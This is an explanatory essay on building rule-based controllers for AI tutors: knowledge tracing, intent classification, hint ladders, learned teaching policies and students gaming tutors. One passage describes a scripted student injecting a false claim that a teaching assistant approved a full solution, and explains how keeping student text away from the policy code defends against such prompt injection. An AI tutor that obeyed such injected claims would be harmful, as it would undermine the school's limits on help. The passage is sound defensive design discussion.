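BKT leaves out a lot of potentially useful evidence. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* points out that the standard model doesn't account for a student's overall ability, and that experts must first label every problem with the skill it exercises. Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four parameters with a neural network that takes a student's sequence of answers and outputs the probability of a right answer to the next question. The network can also learn relations between skills that nobody specified.

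The gain in prediction is often modest. In the same article, BKT extended with general student ability and automatic discovery of skills comes within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight real data sets. In *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, Pavlik and Eglington find logistic regression models that outperform two well-known neural methods, despite being much simpler. Their approach searches automatically for useful features of the student's history, so part of the neural networks' advantage may have come from using more evidence, which a simpler model can also do.

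A neural network makes the decision harder to explain than BKT does, because a teacher can't check its calculation or its weights by hand. If a parent asks why the next topic is still closed, a teacher with the BKT parameters and the list of answers can redo the calculation on paper and spot an absurd guess rate.

Swapping the model also changes what the threshold means, so a developer who keeps the old threshold has changed the mastery rule even though its code is the same. A network trained to predict answers gives the probability that the next answer will be right, not the probability that the student knows the skill. In the worked example, a student who certainly knows the skill still slips 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a right answer can never exceed 0.90, and a gate that required 0.95 would never open. Doroudi and Brunskill had this problem when they used a prediction-based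 model on simulated students who slipped 20% of the time, and they lowered the threshold to 0.80.

Language models can also use evidence from conversation. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) cites work by Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) in which tracing knowledge through tutoring dialogues predicted right answers better than traditional methods. This may be because dialogue includes explanations such as "I took away 5 because it had been added", which is good evidence that a student understands the step but which BKT cannot use. However, the estimate then depends on how one model interprets the text, so it may change when the developer updates the model or rise because a student writes confidently. This is one reason to keep student text away from the controller's own records.

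### Reading what students type

A controller may need to interpret free text even if it never uses that text to estimate mastery. For instance, it has to recognise that a student is asking for a worked example before it can apply a policy on worked examples. This problem is central to a system that Brisson and colleagues built to answer questions in a French-language university course on designing databases for business decisions. Ordinary code identifies what the student is asking for, selects passages from the teacher's notes and sets the structure of the reply, and a language model then writes the wording.

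The code has to identify an intent and a concept. The five intents are define, explain, illustrate, compare, and identify (the student describes something and wants its name), and there are 43 concepts. The question "What is a natural key?" should produce the pair "define" and "natural key". The system then fetches the definition, adds the definition of the broader term "key", and tells the language model to distinguish a natural key from a business key, since students often confuse them.

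To find the intent, the code adds up points for linguistic signals, such as 3 for certain action verbs and 5 for certain sentence patterns. If no intent reaches 3 points, or if several do, it abstains. To find the concept, it looks for the concept's name in the question, allowing for misspellings and changes of word order.

Before testing the classification of what students were asking for, the researchers checked whether the system needed it, and found that it did. Many chatbots skip this step and search the course notes for passages similar to the question. On the real questions, such a search put the required kind of passage among its top 15 results only 63% of the time. The rate was 89% for definitions but only 14% for comparisons, because a passage comparing two concepts may not closely resemble a question about them.

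The main test used 195 questions that 24 students had typed over three weeks, which the teacher labelled afterwards. The researchers compared the rules with three free language-model services on the same classification task. They also ran all four on 96 questions that the teacher had written to cover the intents evenly. The last two columns of the table give F1 for the "explain" intent, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the "explain" questions and wrongly includes few others.

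| Reader | Real questions it answered | Detected pairs that were right | "Explain" on designed questions | "Explain" on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 32% | 73% | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 60% | 58 | 87 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 18% | 45 | 24 |
| OpenRouter's free service | 81% | 40% | 32 | 50 |

On the designed questions, the rules had the highest average score for detecting intents, although their lead over Gemini was too small to be statistically reliable. On students' real questions, they scored well below Gemini. The drop was steepest for "explain", which made up a quarter of the designed questions but 44% of the real ones. The rules found only 8 of the 86 real "explain" questions (9%), though every question they labelled "explain" was labelled correctly. They recognised the standard phrasing, with an imperative verb and an explicit signal, which students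 mostly didn't use. About 19% of the real set consisted of greetings, follow-ups and off-topic messages, which the designed set didn't include.

A developer who had tested only on the designed questions would have thought the rules were competitive with the best model. In both tests, the code always gave the same output for the same input, which made its failures easy to reproduce and trace but did not make them less frequent.

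The language models in this comparison are small or old by now, and the researchers chose them because they had no budget for better ones. A current model would probably read far more of the questions correctly, so the result is better evidence about hand-written rules than about the limits of language models.

### What abstaining costs

Brisson and colleagues defend the low coverage by arguing that abstaining does less harm than giving a wrong answer. A misread question leads to the wrong passages and the wrong kind of explanation, and the student gets no sign of the error. If the system abstains, it can ask the student to rephrase. Of the 133 messages on which the rules abstained, 37 were off-topic or social, so abstaining was correct.

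That leaves 96 genuine questions without an answer from the rules, about three in five of all the genuine questions students asked. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a misreading does. A rough calculation from the published scores implies that the genuine questions contained 177 correct pairs. The rules found 41 of these and added 15 wrong ones, while Gemini found 138 and added 92. Switching from the rules to Gemini therefore gains 97 right readings but adds 77 wrong ones. If an abstention counts as zero, the rules are better than Gemini only when a wrong reading does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more than about 2.7 times as much harm, the rules are worse than refusing every question, because more than a quarter of the pairs they detected were wrong.

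For a chatbot that explains database terms, a wrong reading probably delays the student by a minute and causes some confusion, so Gemini looks like the better choice. A wrong reading would matter more if it decided whether to release the answer to an exam question. Whether abstention is safe depends on what the controller does with the reading, so it can't be settled for tutoring systems in general.

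Combining the two readers, so that the rules answered when they could and Gemini handled the rest, cut calls to the language model by about a third. But the combination scored lower overall than Gemini alone (63.5 against 67.8), because the rules went first and misread some questions that Gemini would have read correctly.

Abstentions also affect some students more than others. A system that recognises only standard phrasing will fail to answer students who write informally or don't yet know the proper terms, and those students may most need an explanation. The study did not compare these students with others, so the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers suggest replying to an unclear question with a follow-up that helps the student say what is puzzling them. They leave open whether students would learn more from that than from a system that always tries to answer.

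In the algebra tutor, the attempt rule can avoid most of this if it counts only lines typed into the equation box. If students may also make their attempt in the chat, the controller has to classify messages like "do I get rid of the 5 somehow?" When the reader abstains, the safe default for the rule as written is to leave the state at "Not tried", although the gate will then refuse hints to some students who have tried. If the reader wrongly counts a message as an attempt, the gate releases a hint too early while its record shows full compliance.

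A deterministic rule is only as reliable as its inputs. A school that relies on the mastery rule should record the parameters with each decision and regularly test a sample of the students who passed. If a fifth of them can't solve 3x − 5 = 20, the school needs to fix the mastery estimate, because changing the rule won't make the estimate more accurate.

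## Writing the controller's rules

A student types 3x = 25 and clicks "Help". The attempt rule now permits a hint, and many hints would satisfy the disclosure rule. The controller needs more rules to choose among them, and those rules can conflict.

### When two rules disagree

The school's three rules can't conflict, because a tutor that says nothing follows all of them. Conflicts become possible when some rules propose actions. For example, one rule might propose a hint whenever a student asks for one, while another forbids hints before the student's first attempt.

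*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) settles such conflicts with a fixed order of priority. Its mathematics tutor, Ensemble of Specialized LLMs (ES-LLMs), has six specialists that are sets of ordinary rules, despite the name. The system calls a language model only once per turn, to word the result. AssessmentBot updates the BKT estimate after each attempt. FeedbackBot responds to right and wrong answers, ScaffoldBot proposes hints of three strengths, and MotivatorBot proposes encouragement after a run of errors or when the student's confidence is low. TutorBot moves the student on when the mastery estimate passes 0.95. EthicsBot guards against harmful content and against students who try to collect hints without working.

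The controller, which Kadir calls the orchestrator, ranks its safety layer first, followed by assessment, feedback, scaffolding and motivation. A higher layer can suppress a lower one's actions, an arrangement Kadir borrowed from robotics.

Suppose a student opens the problem 3x + 5 = 20, types nothing in the equation box and asks how to solve it. The turn could run as follows.

1. ScaffoldBot proposes HINT_FULL, its strongest hint, and MotivatorBot proposes encouragement.
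2. EthicsBot finds an attempt count of 0 and outputs DENY_HINT.
3. Safety outranks scaffolding, so DENY_HINT suppresses HINT_FULL. The encouragement doesn't conflict with the denial and can stay.
4. The orchestrator passes the remaining decisions, in order, to the renderer.

The renderer receives these decisions and an instruction to write one reply from them without changing them. It also receives a short context: the skill, the mastery estimate (say 0.30), the attempt count, the state of the constraints and the relevant part of the conversation. HINT_FULL is no longer in the list. In Kadir's interface, the student sees a reply beginning "I need to see you try first" and a "HINT DENIED" badge.

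The priority order guarantees what the renderer receives, but not what it writes, and the context can include information the renderer shouldn't have. If a skill is called "subtract the constant from both sides", the name states the decisive step, and the renderer might mention it while explaining the purpose of the problem. A neutral label such as "skill 14" keeps the name from revealing the step.

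A fixed order is easy to explain to a teacher, and it saves the designer from considering each of the 15 pairs of specialists separately. But a student who has no idea how to begin gets the same refusal every time, perhaps with some encouragement. Reviewers also found the scaffolding unnecessary for easy problems such as 3 + 0, so Kadir suggests sending these straight to the language model. That would save effort, but the rules would no longer cover those problems, so the code that labels a problem "easy" would determine where the attempt rule applies.

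### Eight levels of help

Part of the bluntness comes from treating a hint as something the tutor either gives or refuses. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses. It ranks help on a ladder of eight rungs, and each turn the controller sets the help ceiling at one of them. Pisan's students program in C++, so the last column adapts the ladder to algebra.

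| Rung | Kind of help | For 3x + 5 = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement with no new content | "Keep going." |
| H1 | A clearer statement of the problem | "Find the value of x that makes the two sides equal." |
| H2 | A pointer to a concept or a page of notes | "Look at the notes on balancing equations." |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step | "What else is on the same side as 3x?" |
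| H4 | The approach in words, without code | "Undo the addition, then the multiplication." |
| H5 | A worked example of a different problem | The full solution of 2x + 3 = 11 |
| H6 | An outline with the key parts left blank | 3x + 5 − __ = 20 − __ |
| H7 | The full solution | 3x = 15, so x = 5 |

The adaptation shows that a ladder does not transfer unchanged from one subject to another. In programming, H4 leaves the student a lot to do because turning a description into working code is much of the exercise, but in this equation, "undo the addition" is practically the decisive step. A school that wants to keep the disclosure rule should therefore set the ceiling no higher than H3 until the controller releases the answer.

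The ladder also makes the attempt rule less strict. If the school counts only H2 and above as hints, a student who cannot start can still get H1, a restatement of the problem. A teacher can write H1 beforehand, so the controller doesn't have to rely on a language model to keep the help at that level.

### Computing the help ceiling

Pisan computes the ceiling in ordinary code that makes no calls to a language model. The calculation amounts to five steps.

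1. Start from the student's mastery. A lower estimate gives a higher ceiling, and if several learning goals are in play, the code uses the one that allows the most help.
2. If the student has shown faulty code and asked for help, raise the ceiling to H4 unless it is already higher.
3. If the instructor has switched on "explain mode", raise it to H7.
4. If the student is taking a mastery exam on this goal, lower it almost to zero.
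5. If the student is under a restriction for misconduct, apply that limit last, so that nothing can lift it.

Suppose the mastery bands give H5 below 0.50, H3 from 0.50 to 0.80 and H2 above that. A student at 0.92 gets H2, because Pisan wants students who nearly know a skill to struggle productively with it. If the same student shows faulty code, the ceiling rises to H4. Explain mode raises it to H7, and an exam lowers it whatever the other settings are. If the code applied steps 3 and 4 in the opposite order, an instructor who forgot to switch off explain mode would give out full solutions during the exam.

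The second step is an exception that Pisan added after a test with scripted students. A confident student would get a low ceiling on help, then show a buggy program and ask what was wrong. Any useful answer exceeded the ceiling, so a second model that checked the replies kept sending them back for revision. The low ceiling suited students who had not thought about the problem, but this one had and was stuck on the execution.

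The algebra tutor needs a similar exception. A student with an estimate of 0.92 who types 3x = 25 has probably made a slip, and a pointer to the notes on balancing equations won't help much. Model tracing has already identified the sign error, so the controller can raise the ceiling from H2 to H3 and let the renderer generate a question about what happened to the 5.

### Keeping the student's words away from the ceiling

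One of Pisan's scripted students claims that a teaching assistant has approved the request for a solution. A language model might accept this claim, but the code that sets the ceiling never receives it. That code reads only trusted state, meaning data the user cannot edit, such as logged attempts. This separation also protects the code against prompt injection, in which someone writes text that a model wrongly treats as instructions.

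Students can still influence trusted state by what they do. Under the first step, a student who answers wrong on purpose will lower the mastery estimate and raise the ceiling. But this takes longer than typing a false claim and leaves a record.

The tutor has to know roughly what the student is asking for, so Pisan uses a small language model as a classifier. It returns a label from a fixed list (a genuine question, an attempt, a demand for the solution, an injection and so on), the learning goals involved, and whether the message contains an attempt at code. The classifier cannot write free text, so a student cannot use it to pass an instruction to the next component, as they could try to do if it wrote a summary.

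A student's words can affect the ceiling through the label the classifier gives them, because the policy code's exception for faulty code depends on that label. In one test, the classifier labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so the exception did not apply and the ceiling was too low. Pisan then extended the exception to any message closely related to code. Pisan's conclusion that a fooled classifier can at worst send the message down the wrong route, since the policy code still caps the ceiling, therefore mostly holds, but the exception complicates it.

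The fixed list keeps this effect small enough to calculate. In the example above, a student at 0.92 who pastes in irrelevant code can move the ceiling from H2 to H4, and neither rung allows code in the reply. A developer can check every label this way and decide whether the worst result is acceptable. The algebra tutor can avoid the problem by counting only lines in the equation box, as with the attempt rule.

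A fixed list of labels offers much less protection when nothing else limits the help a tutor gives. *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance* (Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor called MALA, in which a language model classifies each message and sends it to one of four modules: hints, explanations, feedback, or a fallback for everything else. Each module is a language model with its own prompt. The hint module is told to give minimal help, while the explanation module is allowed to explain concepts freely.

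MALA's separate modules make it easier to maintain, since a developer can trace a bad reply to one module and edit its prompt without disturbing the others. But the classifier's label directly selects the kind of help. If a student writes "explain the concept of getting rid of the 5" and the classifier chooses the explanation module, no separate code prevents that module from explaining the decisive step. A wrong label can therefore remove the restriction on help. Pisan's tutor also uses a classifier that returns a label, but its ceiling on help stays in place when the label is wrong.

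### One writer for the student's record

State can be trusted only if the program controls what can change it. Suppose a student writes in the chat, "I already tried this on paper", and the component that manages the conversation sets the attempt count to 1. The attempt rule will then release a hint based only on the student's claim.

Pisan prevents this by letting only one component write mastery and progress records, through a fixed set of permitted changes. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2026) applies the same principle to a programming tutor with six agents, some of which rely on a language model. An agent can read the student's record and propose a change, but only the orchestrator can save one. When proposals overlap, the agent that assesses submitted work takes priority, followed by the agent that profiles the student and then the rest. The orchestrator checks each proposal against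 a schema, a formal description of what the record may contain. It rejects and logs any that are malformed or in conflict, and saves the others as one update so a crash can't leave the record half changed.

Having a single writer makes it possible to trace a number to its source, but the number can still be wrong. In IntelliCode, a language model reviews students' code as part of the assessment. If it overrates a weak program, the schema check will still accept the inflated mastery estimate.

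### Testing every combination

Because the ceiling comes from a short calculation on trusted state, a developer can test it without calling a language model. Pisan runs more than 500 such tests after every change. Some check the system's structure, for example that the policy code imports nothing that could carry student text and that only the designated writer modifies the student's record.

For the algebra tutor, the tests could cover every case. Three mastery bands and five yes-or-no facts (an attempt, a diagnosed error, an exam, explain mode, a conduct restriction) give 96 combinations. A classifier with eight possible labels raises the total to 768, which a computer can check almost instantly. The developer would write down conditions that must always hold, such as "the ceiling during an exam is never above H0", and the program would search for exceptions.

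The search can also uncover conflicts between the school's requirements. With the five steps above, explain mode gives H7 to a student who has not attempted the problem, which breaks the attempt rule as written. Perhaps the teacher's permission should override the rule, or perhaps explain mode should wait for an attempt. Either choice is defensible, but it is better to decide before a student runs into the conflict.

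Exhaustive tests confirm only that the code computes the ceiling the designer specified. They would have passed the original version, in which confident students could get no help with a bug. Pisan warns that they can't show that the tutor teaches well, or that the language model stays below the ceiling when a student presses it.

### Learning the policy from data

A designer has to choose many numbers in the five steps, and may have little evidence that a student at 0.92 should get H2 rather than H3. An alternative to choosing them by hand is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which action in each situation leads to the highest total numerical reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions.

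The familiar mastery rule already resembles such a policy. It keeps setting exercises until its estimate of the student's knowledge passes 0.95, as a program would if it were rewarded each time that happened. A program rewarded only when the student really knew the skill might teach quite differently, but no log records when a student really knows a skill.

Researchers have tested learned teaching policies on students since the 1960s. A review of work up to the end of 2018 found about 40 controlled experiments. In 21 of them the learned policy outperformed every alternative, ten found no significant difference, and in one it did worse than an alternative. The rest had mixed results or helped only weaker students. The successes came mostly from narrow tasks such as choosing the next vocabulary flashcard, where psychologists have good models of forgetting and each word is nearly independent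 of the others. None of the experiments on ordering interdependent topics, the closest match to an algebra course, found a clear advantage over all the alternatives. The comparisons were also often weak. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for all or some students, 17 tested the learned policy only against random choices or other policies with no record of success.

Kadir planned to try reinforcement learning in place of the fixed rules of ES-LLMs. A later paper, Kadir (2026), *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, reports a comparison that went against the learned policy. It used five types of help:

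- A0 asks the student for the next step.
- A1 points to a subgoal but withholds the decisive calculation.
- A2 states a concept.
- A3 names a procedure.
- A4 gives a worked answer, if the student has authorisation for one.

The data were 942,816 events from 1,709 users of ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. For each event, Kadir recorded the student's mastery estimate, recent errors, earlier hints and time spent, and matched what the tutor had done to the closest of the five actions. A method called fitted Q then estimated the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It subtracted a penalty for actions with few examples and chose the action with the highest remaining value.

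The reward was 10 points for a correct answer in the same row of the log, with small deductions for wrong answers and larger ones for giving the solution too soon. But rows that record a hint almost never record an answer, so their rate of correct answers was about zero, compared with 58% for A1. A hint therefore looked worthless no matter how much it helped the student later. The learned policy chose A1 in 92.7% of cases and A0 in nearly all the others, so it hardly ever gave a concept or procedure hint.

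This policy scored slightly higher on its own reward than a fixed rule that always chose A1 (5.760 against 5.723), but slightly lower on a measure based on students' later attempts (6.012 against 6.071). Kadir then compared the two on 599 tutoring prompts. The same fixed code worded the replies for both, and three language models judged them. At least one judge flagged a leak in 232 of the learned policy's replies and in 54 of the fixed rule's. The fixed rule also scored higher for correctness and helpfulness. Only one judge flagged each of the flagged replies, so the difference in leaks comes from cases where the judges disagreed.

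This is good evidence against learning a policy from that reward, but weak evidence against learned policies in general. The log did not come from an experiment, and Kadir did not measure whether anyone learned more. The result does show that a policy learned with a respectable algorithm from almost a million events can be worse than one line of code, so a developer should always try the simple alternative too.

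A trial with real students had a better result. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a learned policy chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the learned policy scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The difference was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python.

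The policy tracked three quantities for each student: initial performance, speed of learning and the highest level the student was likely to reach. It kept many possible combinations of values and gave more weight to those that fitted the student's behaviour. Before each problem, it simulated many possible problem sequences, picked the one with the best predicted result and used its first problem. Chung and colleagues had rejected standard BKT because students rarely get a program right on the first try, so BKT's estimate would never have reached mastery.

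Much of the evidence came from a language model that counted serious attempts and rated students' conversations with the chatbot. By Pisan's standard this is not trusted state, since a student could write messages that merely look thoughtful. This could do little harm in this course because the policy chose only among four levels of difficulty, so a student who fooled the language model would get a badly matched exercise but not the answer. Everyone also had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

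The trial compared a learned policy with a fixed sequence, so it does not show that a learned policy beats a good handwritten one, such as a mastery rule. It does suggest that a school can let a learned policy choose among actions the controller's rules already permit, and keep the limits in code. Pisan's tutor does this on a small scale. A language model suggests how to open each reply, such as with an analogy or a request for a prediction, but the program drops any suggestion that would exceed the ceiling.

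### The cost of writing rules by hand

Handwritten rules have a reputation for being slow to develop. *AI2T* (2024) cites an estimate that a model-tracing tutor takes up to 200 to 300 hours to develop for each hour of instruction. Better authoring tools reduced this to between 50 and 100 hours. With the paper's system, also called AI2T, the tutor's author teaches the program instead of coding it, by solving problems and grading the program's attempts until it has learned the steps.

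Language models have removed a different part of the work by producing the dialogue. The controller still has to decide what to infer about the student and how to act on it. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of 88 studies, those decisions are now the hard part.

A language model can help draft the controller's rules. In *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026), Dass, Puri and colleagues used one to turn lecture transcripts from a graduate course on AI into formal models of 23 skills. Each model lists goals, steps and the conditions for moving from one step to the next, and a tutor called Ivy uses it to explain procedures. Experts had needed six to seven hours to write such a model from scratch. Correcting a draft took an average of 1.9 hours for the five models the researchers timed. If that average held for all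 23, the total would fall from about 150 hours to 44.

Every draft had the correct format, and on average 97% of the transitions had a substantial condition. Automatic checks could confirm that a condition was present but not that it was the right one. Experts still spent much of their time on the conditions, tightening them, adding missing transitions and handling overlooked edge cases. A mistake in one part often meant correcting other parts that referred to it.

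For 3x + 5 = 20, a language model can easily draft the rule "subtract the constant, then divide". A teacher still has to notice that some students will divide by 3 first and write x + 5/3 = 20/3. That line is correct, but a tutor that had only the drafted rule and followed the Algebra Cognitive Tutor's policy of marking unrecognised steps wrong would reject it every time.

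## How students and teachers got round rules that worked as written

A teacher can correct a rule that rejects x + 5/3 = 20/3 once somebody notices the mistake. But a rule can also work exactly as its author intended and still defeat its purpose, which is harder to notice because the log contains no errors. Schools had this problem long before tutors used language models, so these failures came from the rules, not from a model's wording.

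### Trying every number

Suppose a student opens 3x + 5 = 20 and types x = 1 through x = 5 in turn. The tutor marks the first four wrong and the last one right. The student has found the answer without doing any algebra, and neither rule was broken. The attempt rule held because the student tried the problem before getting a hint, and the disclosure rule held because no hint revealed the answer or the decisive step.

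Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, use "gaming the system" to mean getting right answers and moving forward by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. They watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use a Cognitive Tutor for two lessons on scatterplots. An observer went round each class in a fixed order, so that dramatic behaviour would not attract extra attention, and watched each student for 20 seconds at a time while appearing to look at someone else. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

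Students spent 3% of their time gaming the tutor and 11% chatting about other things, but gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to lower scores on the final test (a correlation of −0.38, against −0.19 for chatting). Observers saw 17 of the 70 students (24%) game at least once. The eight who gamed most averaged 44% on the test, compared with 78% for the 53 who were never seen gaming.

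Much of that gap existed before the lessons, since the eight averaged 8% on a pre-test and the 53 averaged 49%. A fairer comparison is with the 24 non-gamers who also started low, averaging 7%, and who reached 68%. With so few heavy gamers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the overall correlation remained after the researchers allowed for pre-test scores and general achievement.

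Baker and colleagues suggest that gaming could matter so much, even at 3% of the time, because students game on exactly the steps they find hardest, where they have most to learn. Another possible explanation they give is that gaming is a sign of a student who wants to finish rather than learn, and who learns less even when not gaming.

According to *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, the researchers set out to study off-task behaviour in general and would not have included gaming at all if they had designed the study to test a single hypothesis. Gaming turned out to be common in other tutoring systems too. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game at least sometimes across the systems that researchers had studied.

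A patient student can advance without learning, despite the mastery rule. The rule counts only the first try at each step, so a student who gets those tries wrong is given another problem instead of advancing. But Baker and colleagues point out that the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones. Teachers also told them that they moved students to the next lesson so that they would not fall too far behind.

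Baker and colleagues warned that closing each loophole could start an arms race and hinder the majority of students, who never game the system. They suggested detecting gaming as it happens and responding only to the students who do it. They also proposed an on-screen "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, to reward trying to learn ("or at least persuading the software you were attempting to learn"). As they concede in the brackets, students could game the meter too.

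One tutor built on this idea had an animated character called Scooter, which looked displeased when it detected gaming and set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Students gamed less with Scooter. But changing the lesson may reduce gaming more than responding to individual students does. LearnLab's *Baker Choices in LE Space*, a project page from a learning-research centre, reports that differences between lessons generally predict gaming better than differences between students. In the algebra tutor, a teacher could replace 3x + 5 = 20 with 3x + 5 = 21, which changes the answer to 16/3. Students won't reach that answer by counting upwards, so the controller needs no new rule.

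### Clicking through to the last hint

Many Cognitive Tutors give hints in a fixed sequence from vague to specific. The last one, called the bottom-out hint, states what to type. For 3x + 5 = 20, the hints might be "What is being added to the x term?", then "How could you undo adding 5?", then "Type 3x = 15." Designers introduced the sequence partly because students overused an earlier feature that gave them the answer whenever they asked.

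A student who clicks three times in two seconds gets all three hints in the right order. The designer wanted the student to think after each hint, but the rule only requires a click. Aleven and Koedinger were among the researchers who documented this early. LearnLab's *Help abuse* reports a later study by Aleven and colleagues in which students using one unit of a geometry tutor abused the hints on 36% of their actions. If a burst of rapid clicks counts as a single action, the figure falls to 14%, which is probably closer to how often students decided to abuse the hints.

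Some of this may be harmless. According to LearnLab, students typically study the last hint for some time before following it, so some may be using it as a worked example. Timestamped logs can show that a student skipped the first two hints, but not whether the student understood the third.

Some designers responded by making students wait before each new hint, and others removed the last hint. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet shown conclusively that these measures worked. Removing the last hint also leaves a student stuck if the earlier hints made no sense to them.

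A more ambitious fix was to teach students how to use help. The Help Tutor applied model tracing to help-seeking. Its rules described when a sensible student would try a step, ask for a hint or read one more carefully, and it commented when a student did something else. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues list two classroom geometry studies, with 60 students in 2005 and 84 in 2006. Students made fewer help-seeking errors while the Help Tutor was running, but the researchers found no evidence that students learned more geometry. Baker and colleagues had raised the possibility that a tutor could suppress gaming without improving learning, if gaming is only a symptom of how a student approaches the work.

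### The assistance dilemma

Geometry students also made the opposite mistake. They often waited a long time before asking for a hint and rarely opened the tutor's glossary. If the designer makes hints harder to get, these students will struggle even longer.

Researchers on the Cognitive Tutors coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how to balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. Help lets a student move on, and the student may learn from seeing the step done correctly. Producing the step unaided gives practice that reading a hint does not, but a student who doesn't know enough to produce it will spend the time guessing. The right balance depends on the student, the step and how the student uses the help, and nobody has a general formula for it.

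One partial answer is to give hints when a model predicts that a student needs them. In a tutor for propositional logic, students who received such hints did better on a later test than a control group. But the controller then has to rely on one more estimate, and the prediction was tested in a subject very different from most of a school's curriculum.

The attempt rule requires every student to try once before getting help. This is reasonable for a student who half remembers how to solve equations. But a student who has never seen an equation like this has nothing sensible to try and will soon discover that typing any number unlocks the hints, so the rule only adds a pointless step.

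### When the gate never opens

A mastery gate rests on the assumption that a student who keeps practising will eventually learn the skill. Beck and Gong studied students who kept practising without learning it, which they called wheel spinning. *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, by Wan and Beck, gives Beck and Gong's definition as failing to master a skill after ten practice opportunities. Beck and Gong found wheel spinning in about 31% of student-skill pairs in the Cognitive Algebra Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments. They also found that students who did not master a skill quickly would probably never master it.

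Such a student is learning nothing, but the log looks exactly as the designers of the mastery rule intended. The estimate stays below the threshold, so the gate stays closed and the tutor supplies another problem.

The cut-off at ten is a convention, and some students would have passed on the eleventh try. But Wan and Beck counted three right answers in a row as mastery, which they call a fairly weak test that probably hides some wheel spinning. In their ASSISTments data, from 7,591 students over most of a year, the share of wheel spinning was about 20%. The figures vary a lot between data sets, but even the lowest is too high to treat wheel spinning as a rare exception.

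Wan and Beck suspected that the students lacked earlier skills. Among students in the lowest of five bands of prerequisite knowledge, half the pairs ended in wheel spinning, compared with 10% in the highest band. But the researchers could predict wheel spinning about as well from performance on two skills chosen at random. Weak prerequisite knowledge may therefore just be a sign that a student struggles with mathematics generally or has little support at home. This makes the difference between the bands weaker evidence than it seems for sending stuck students back to earlier material.

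Wheel spinning may also cause gaming. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2014) statistically analysed observations of students in the Philippines and concluded that confusion caused wheel spinning, that boredom did not, and that wheel spinning led to gaming. They did not run an experiment, so the direction of cause is uncertain. If they are right, a gate that holds confused students in place causes some of the gaming that defeats it. Scooter, which was designed to respond to gaming, had no effect on wheel spinning in the same research.

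Researchers have built models that predict which students will get stuck, but Wan and Beck note that the earlier models did not show how to get those students unstuck. A modest fix for the algebra tutor would be a limit of ten problems without mastery. After that, the controller would stop setting equations like 3x + 5 = 20, alert the teacher and offer something different, perhaps x + 5 = 20. The mastery rule as written does not require any of this, because it only stops students from moving on before mastery.

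### Teachers who moved students past the gate

If a student used up a section's problems without mastering its skills, the Cognitive Tutor promoted the student anyway. Teachers could also reassign a student to any other section at any time. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, counted how often each happened in a large trial of the algebra course. Their data cover 4,460 students at 18 high schools over two years, with a new group of students in the second. The table shows how students' time in a section ended.

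| How the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 | Texas, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student mastered it | 85% | 81% | 59% |
| Software promoted the student without mastery | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| Teacher reassigned the student | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Student stopped using the tutor partway through | 1% | 2% | 15% |

Overall, teachers rarely overrode the gate. The software let students through without mastery about 16 times as often as teachers did in the first year and 7 times as often in the second. Even without teacher overrides, the rule "no new topic without mastery" would have failed to hold in roughly one section in seven.

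In Texas, reassignment rose from 3% to 14% of sections. To find out why, Israni and colleagues checked what each reassigned student's classmates were doing. Some teachers were helping stragglers catch up. In the three states with the most reassignments, at least three quarters of the class had already left the section in about 40% of cases. In the second year, Texas teachers increasingly moved many students out of the same section on the same day. Michigan teachers took nearly everyone out of certain sections, as if they thought those sections weren't worth doing. Across the whole sample, reassignments were more common in the second half of the school year, which would fit pressure from state exams.

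Differences between schools accounted for 43% of the variation in reassignment in the second year, while differences between individual students accounted for 1%. So reassignments mostly did not reflect a judgement that a particular student was ready, or even stuck. Some schools also had the software's supplier change the order of the course, which changed the material that came after the gate without anyone overriding it.

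Only 2% of teachers' reassignments in the first year and 8% in the second sent students back to an earlier unit, although students with gaps in earlier skills might have gained most from going back.

Moving students on may have harmed their learning. Students whom a teacher reassigned at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than classmates with similar pre-test scores and backgrounds. That is large compared with the benefit of the whole course, which was about 0.2 standard deviations in the second year. But teachers did not choose these students at random. Israni and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference as important as the pre-test could account for nearly all of the effect, or mean that the true effect was almost twice as large. The estimates also varied widely between classrooms, and in some, reassigned students did better.

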